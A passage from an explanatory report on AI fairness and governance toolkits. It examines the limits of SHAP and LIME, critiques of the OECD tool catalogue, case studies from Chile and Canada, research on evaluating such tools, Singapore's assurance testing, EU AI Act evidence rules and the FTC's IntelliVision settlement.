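| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

Checking by sex alone or by race alone gives a perfect ratio of 1, but Black women are approved less than half as often as Black men or white women.

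### How serious the faults are

Most objections to SHAP and LIME are about people expecting too much from them, for example by mistaking the explanation of one decision for an account of the whole model. LIME also samples at random, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

Despite these limits, a mention of SHAP is not necessarily a flaw in a governance tool. In the credit study, some versions of SHAP were good at finding inputs that mattered to a refusal. Recommending SHAP for that task is better advice than recommending it for proving a model fair, but tools that do either would count equally towards the 39%.

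The case against the US framework is especially weak. The framework mentions AI Fairness 360, whose documentation for one bias-correction method cites a 2015 paper that uses the 80% threshold. This does not show that a federal agency misapplied the rule. The OECD's 15 entries also include Data Shapley, which estimates the value of individual training records and does not explain predictions. According to Kaye and Dixon, AI Verify is the only one of the seven whose own software runs one of the methods on a model.

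The finding is best read as a warning about how methods spread. A policymaker may cite a popular package that contains a threshold from American hiring law, and a bank elsewhere may then use the threshold without knowing its origin. Kaye and Dixon found that documentation varied widely. They recommend that every tool come with its release date, any test results, its funders, and an explanation of when people should and should not use it.

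*Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the concerns and that the OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with listed tools. Dixon, one of the critics, had helped to create the catalogue.

### Governance tools at work in Chile and Canada

A review of documents cannot show what happens when an agency uses a tool. Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that tools need proper assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may emerge only in use. Two of her earlier case studies give examples.

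*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Chilean agency that hears appeals over medical leave payments bought a model to speed up its work. About 80 people there decide on roughly 200,000 claims a year, many from people on low incomes. The purchase followed a government template that required bidders to assess accuracy, bias and transparency. The agency measured the model's fairness using the difference and the ratio between groups' selection rates.

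Moya, the official in charge of the project, worried that if the tests found little risk of bias, colleagues who supported full automation could argue that the agency no longer needed people to make the decisions. A selection-rate measure cannot support that argument, because a model could score perfectly while wrongly rejecting 10% of valid claims from each sex, leaving thousands of sick people without their income.

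Moya also thought the template gave too much weight to price and too little to a vendor's experience with bias and data protection. But he credited it with making suppliers do the analysis, persuading his colleagues, including those in finance, to take the analysis seriously, and getting him to set aside time for it. The government withdrew the template in December 2023, after about a year, because of a new procurement law. The guidance that followed was optional.

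Since April 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. An agency answers questions about its own system, each answer earns points, and a higher total brings stricter requirements. Officials have changed the scoring as they added questions, so the same system could get a different total in a different year. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* study of Canada (2024) reports that agencies had published 22 assessments, nearly half from the immigration department. The officials who run the process told her that the assessments had improved, especially when legal and subject experts worked on them with IT staff.

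For people outside the government, publication mattered more than the score. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, had long tried to find out how the department's automated systems sorted his clients. The department published an analysis by gender and age with one of its assessments. That analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system for work permits categorised applicants. Lawyers can use these details to challenge a decision, which the score alone doesn't let them do.

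### Evidence that a tool works

Makers and researchers do test these tools, but usually to find out whether people can use them. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications about 27 tools. They distinguish three properties:

- Usability is how easily the intended users can operate the tool.
- Efficacy is whether it can produce the desired result under ideal conditions.
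- Effectiveness is whether using it causes the desired result in a real setting.

Most of the publications examined usability, typically through interviews, workshops or sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. Only four directly discussed effectiveness, and they offer little evidence of it. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in pilot workshops, and neither tested software. A third asserted that a workshop guide would have a social impact, and the fourth observed that usability measures capture only part of a project's success.

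Berman and colleagues found 243 tools in late 2022, excluded 98, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits. The selection left out tools available only under commercial licences, and companies may keep other evaluations private. The four publications therefore cover only public evidence, not everything that makers know. The researchers worked in industry and had built such tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of the evidence.

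A usable tool may fail to reduce harm because people must still report the problems it finds, act on them, and correct them successfully. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fairness tool reveals the problem in 80% of a bank's faulty models. Analysts report it to a manager in three-quarters of those cases, the manager acts on half of the reports, and the correction works two-thirds of the time. The bank then fixes 20% of its faulty models. A better interface that revealed the problem in 95% of them would raise that to only about 24%, while a manager who acted on three-quarters of the reports would raise it to 30%.

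Experiments usually leave out most of these steps. They often ask people to work alone on public data, such as the 1994 American census. In one study, participants acted as a team's decision-maker and read an analysis that a colleague had supposedly prepared, but nobody could object that fixing the model would delay its launch.

Ease of use can work against a tool's purpose. Many makers design tools to fit busy people's existing routines but also hope to change those routines. One publication in the review found that automation saved users time but might leave them understanding less, because they explored less. For example, a bank that can produce a fairness report with one click may spend less time asking whether it chose the right measure.

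Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education and medicine, which also test interventions in messy conditions. One such method, difference-in-differences, could suit a company that introduces a toolkit in some teams before others. If serious faults fell from 10 to 6 per 100 released models in the adopting teams, and from 10 to 8 in the other teams, the toolkit's estimated effect would be a reduction of two faults per 100 models, not four, because the other teams also improved. The estimate is sound only if both sets of teams would have followed the same trend without the toolkit and auditors look equally hard for faults in each.

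### Power, organisations and the people affected

Some of the missing steps depend on who has authority in a company. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined what 27 AI ethics toolkits assume about their users. It found that many toolkits describe fairness as a social problem that calls for a wide range of people, but mostly give technical tasks to individual technical staff.

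An analyst at the bank might learn from such a toolkit how to calculate the gap in approvals between men and women. She would probably find little advice on what to do if her manager refuses to delay the launch, how to consult people the bank has turned down, or who can stop the launch. Earlier research that the paper cites found that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged practitioners from raising such concerns.

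Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits help users work with people without a technical background and treat ethical work as a group activity. They also doubt that a toolkit is always the right format, because a kit suggests that it contains everything needed to solve the problem.

The researchers chose the toolkits for variety from 57 candidates found in May and June 2021, before Microsoft launched its dashboard, so some products may have changed since. They read the toolkits' materials but did not observe companies using them. A maker could fairly answer that no software library can give an analyst the power to overrule her manager, but only if it promises correct calculations and not fair outcomes. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients objected to the experiment itself, and adjusting the city's fairness measure could not have resolved that objection.

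### What a passing report is worth to others

Customers, courts and regulators usually see a toolkit's results only in a report that someone else prepared. Explanations are a particular risk because they can satisfy reviewers while the decisions behind them stay the same. Writers at Knowledge at Wharton call this "interpretability arbitrage" and warn that extensive records of such explanations offer a company limited protection.

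Singapore has tried to make test results more useful to outsiders by bringing in independent testers. In February 2025 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot aimed to establish good practice in testing, according to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, so it is not evidence that testing reduces harm.

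The testers examined each finished application, not just the language model inside it. This matters because a bank's supplier might show that its model scores well on general tests, while the bank's application still leaves savings out of its summaries of loan requests. The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that the organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

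A buyer still needs to check which risks the testers covered. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists four risks covered by the voluntary guidelines that followed the pilot: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The foundation's overview of the testing programme that succeeded the pilot mentions unfair treatment of customers only among the considerations for particular uses. An application could therefore pass on all four risks without anyone having compared its results for men and women.

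In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms, due to start by the third quarter of the year (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026). Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but it does not show that the systems the firm tests are safe. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, which Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, expects to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Without a common method, two firms could test the same chatbot with different questions and reach opposite conclusions.

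### What European law accepts as evidence

The European Union's AI Act classifies models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these models must manage risks, examine training data for bias, allow for human oversight and monitor the models in use. They must also keep technical records, including signed and dated test reports and the metrics used to check for discriminatory effects. A toolkit can produce some of these records, but passing its tests does not prove that a model complies with the Act.

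Companies that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards officially recognised for the AI Act, are legally presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. Providers of lending models assess compliance themselves, without an outside body, although authorities can ask for the records later. A customer who hears that a lending model "conforms to the AI Act" may therefore be relying on the provider's own judgement.

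Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check which date is in force before relying on any of these.

### A claim of "zero bias"

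American law can also penalise companies for exaggerated claims. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no gender or racial bias. The agency also alleged that the company had advertised training the software on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people. The settlement, which became final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups, and requires competent testing to support such claims.

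The FTC's case against IntelliVision concerned advertising for a model, not a toolkit, and a settlement does not set a binding precedent. But the same reasoning could apply to a toolkit maker that advertises a large reduction in discrimination without a study to support it. The FTC's later decision to stop enforcing disparate impact does not remove this risk, because the case was about deceptive claims.

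Vendors can make narrower claims for outsiders to check. An OECD catalogue entry describes a transparency report on facial recognition, produced with a tool from the company Credo AI, that gave separate results for combinations of demographic groups. According to the entry, the test data did not account for how faces change with age, and the images varied too little in quality to represent real conditions. A buyer who needs to recognise older people in poor light would learn from this that the results may not apply.

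### The makers' reply and their marketing

Makers can reply that toolkits inform human judgement and do not certify anything. Singapore has said that AI Verify cannot guarantee that a tested system is free from bias or completely safe, which is consistent with its conclusion that testing needs human experts at every stage. The reply also fits the evidence, since the same correct measurement can support a good or bad decision.

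Marketing often gives a different impression. The AI Verify Foundation describes the combination of AI Verify and Veritas, the fairness toolkit for financial firms, as a "one-stop repository" for fairness, explainability and robustness. It also says that setup time has fallen from 15 minutes to under two. Faster setup makes the software easier to use, but it doesn't show that a bank will treat its customers any better.

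An entry about SHAP and credit risk in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* presents such methods as fundamental to helping banks comply with current and future rules. Under "shortcomings", the same entry warns that the results can be very sensitive to the input data unless developers take considerable care when they train the model. A manager who reads only the benefits could reasonably expect the tool to be enough for compliance.

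A buyer can ask a toolkit's maker to put its more modest position in the contract. The contract could state what the toolkit measures, the conditions under which the maker has tested it, and the decisions the buyer must still make. Chile's procurement guidance applied a similar principle to fairness measures by making the public agency, not the vendor, responsible for choosing them.
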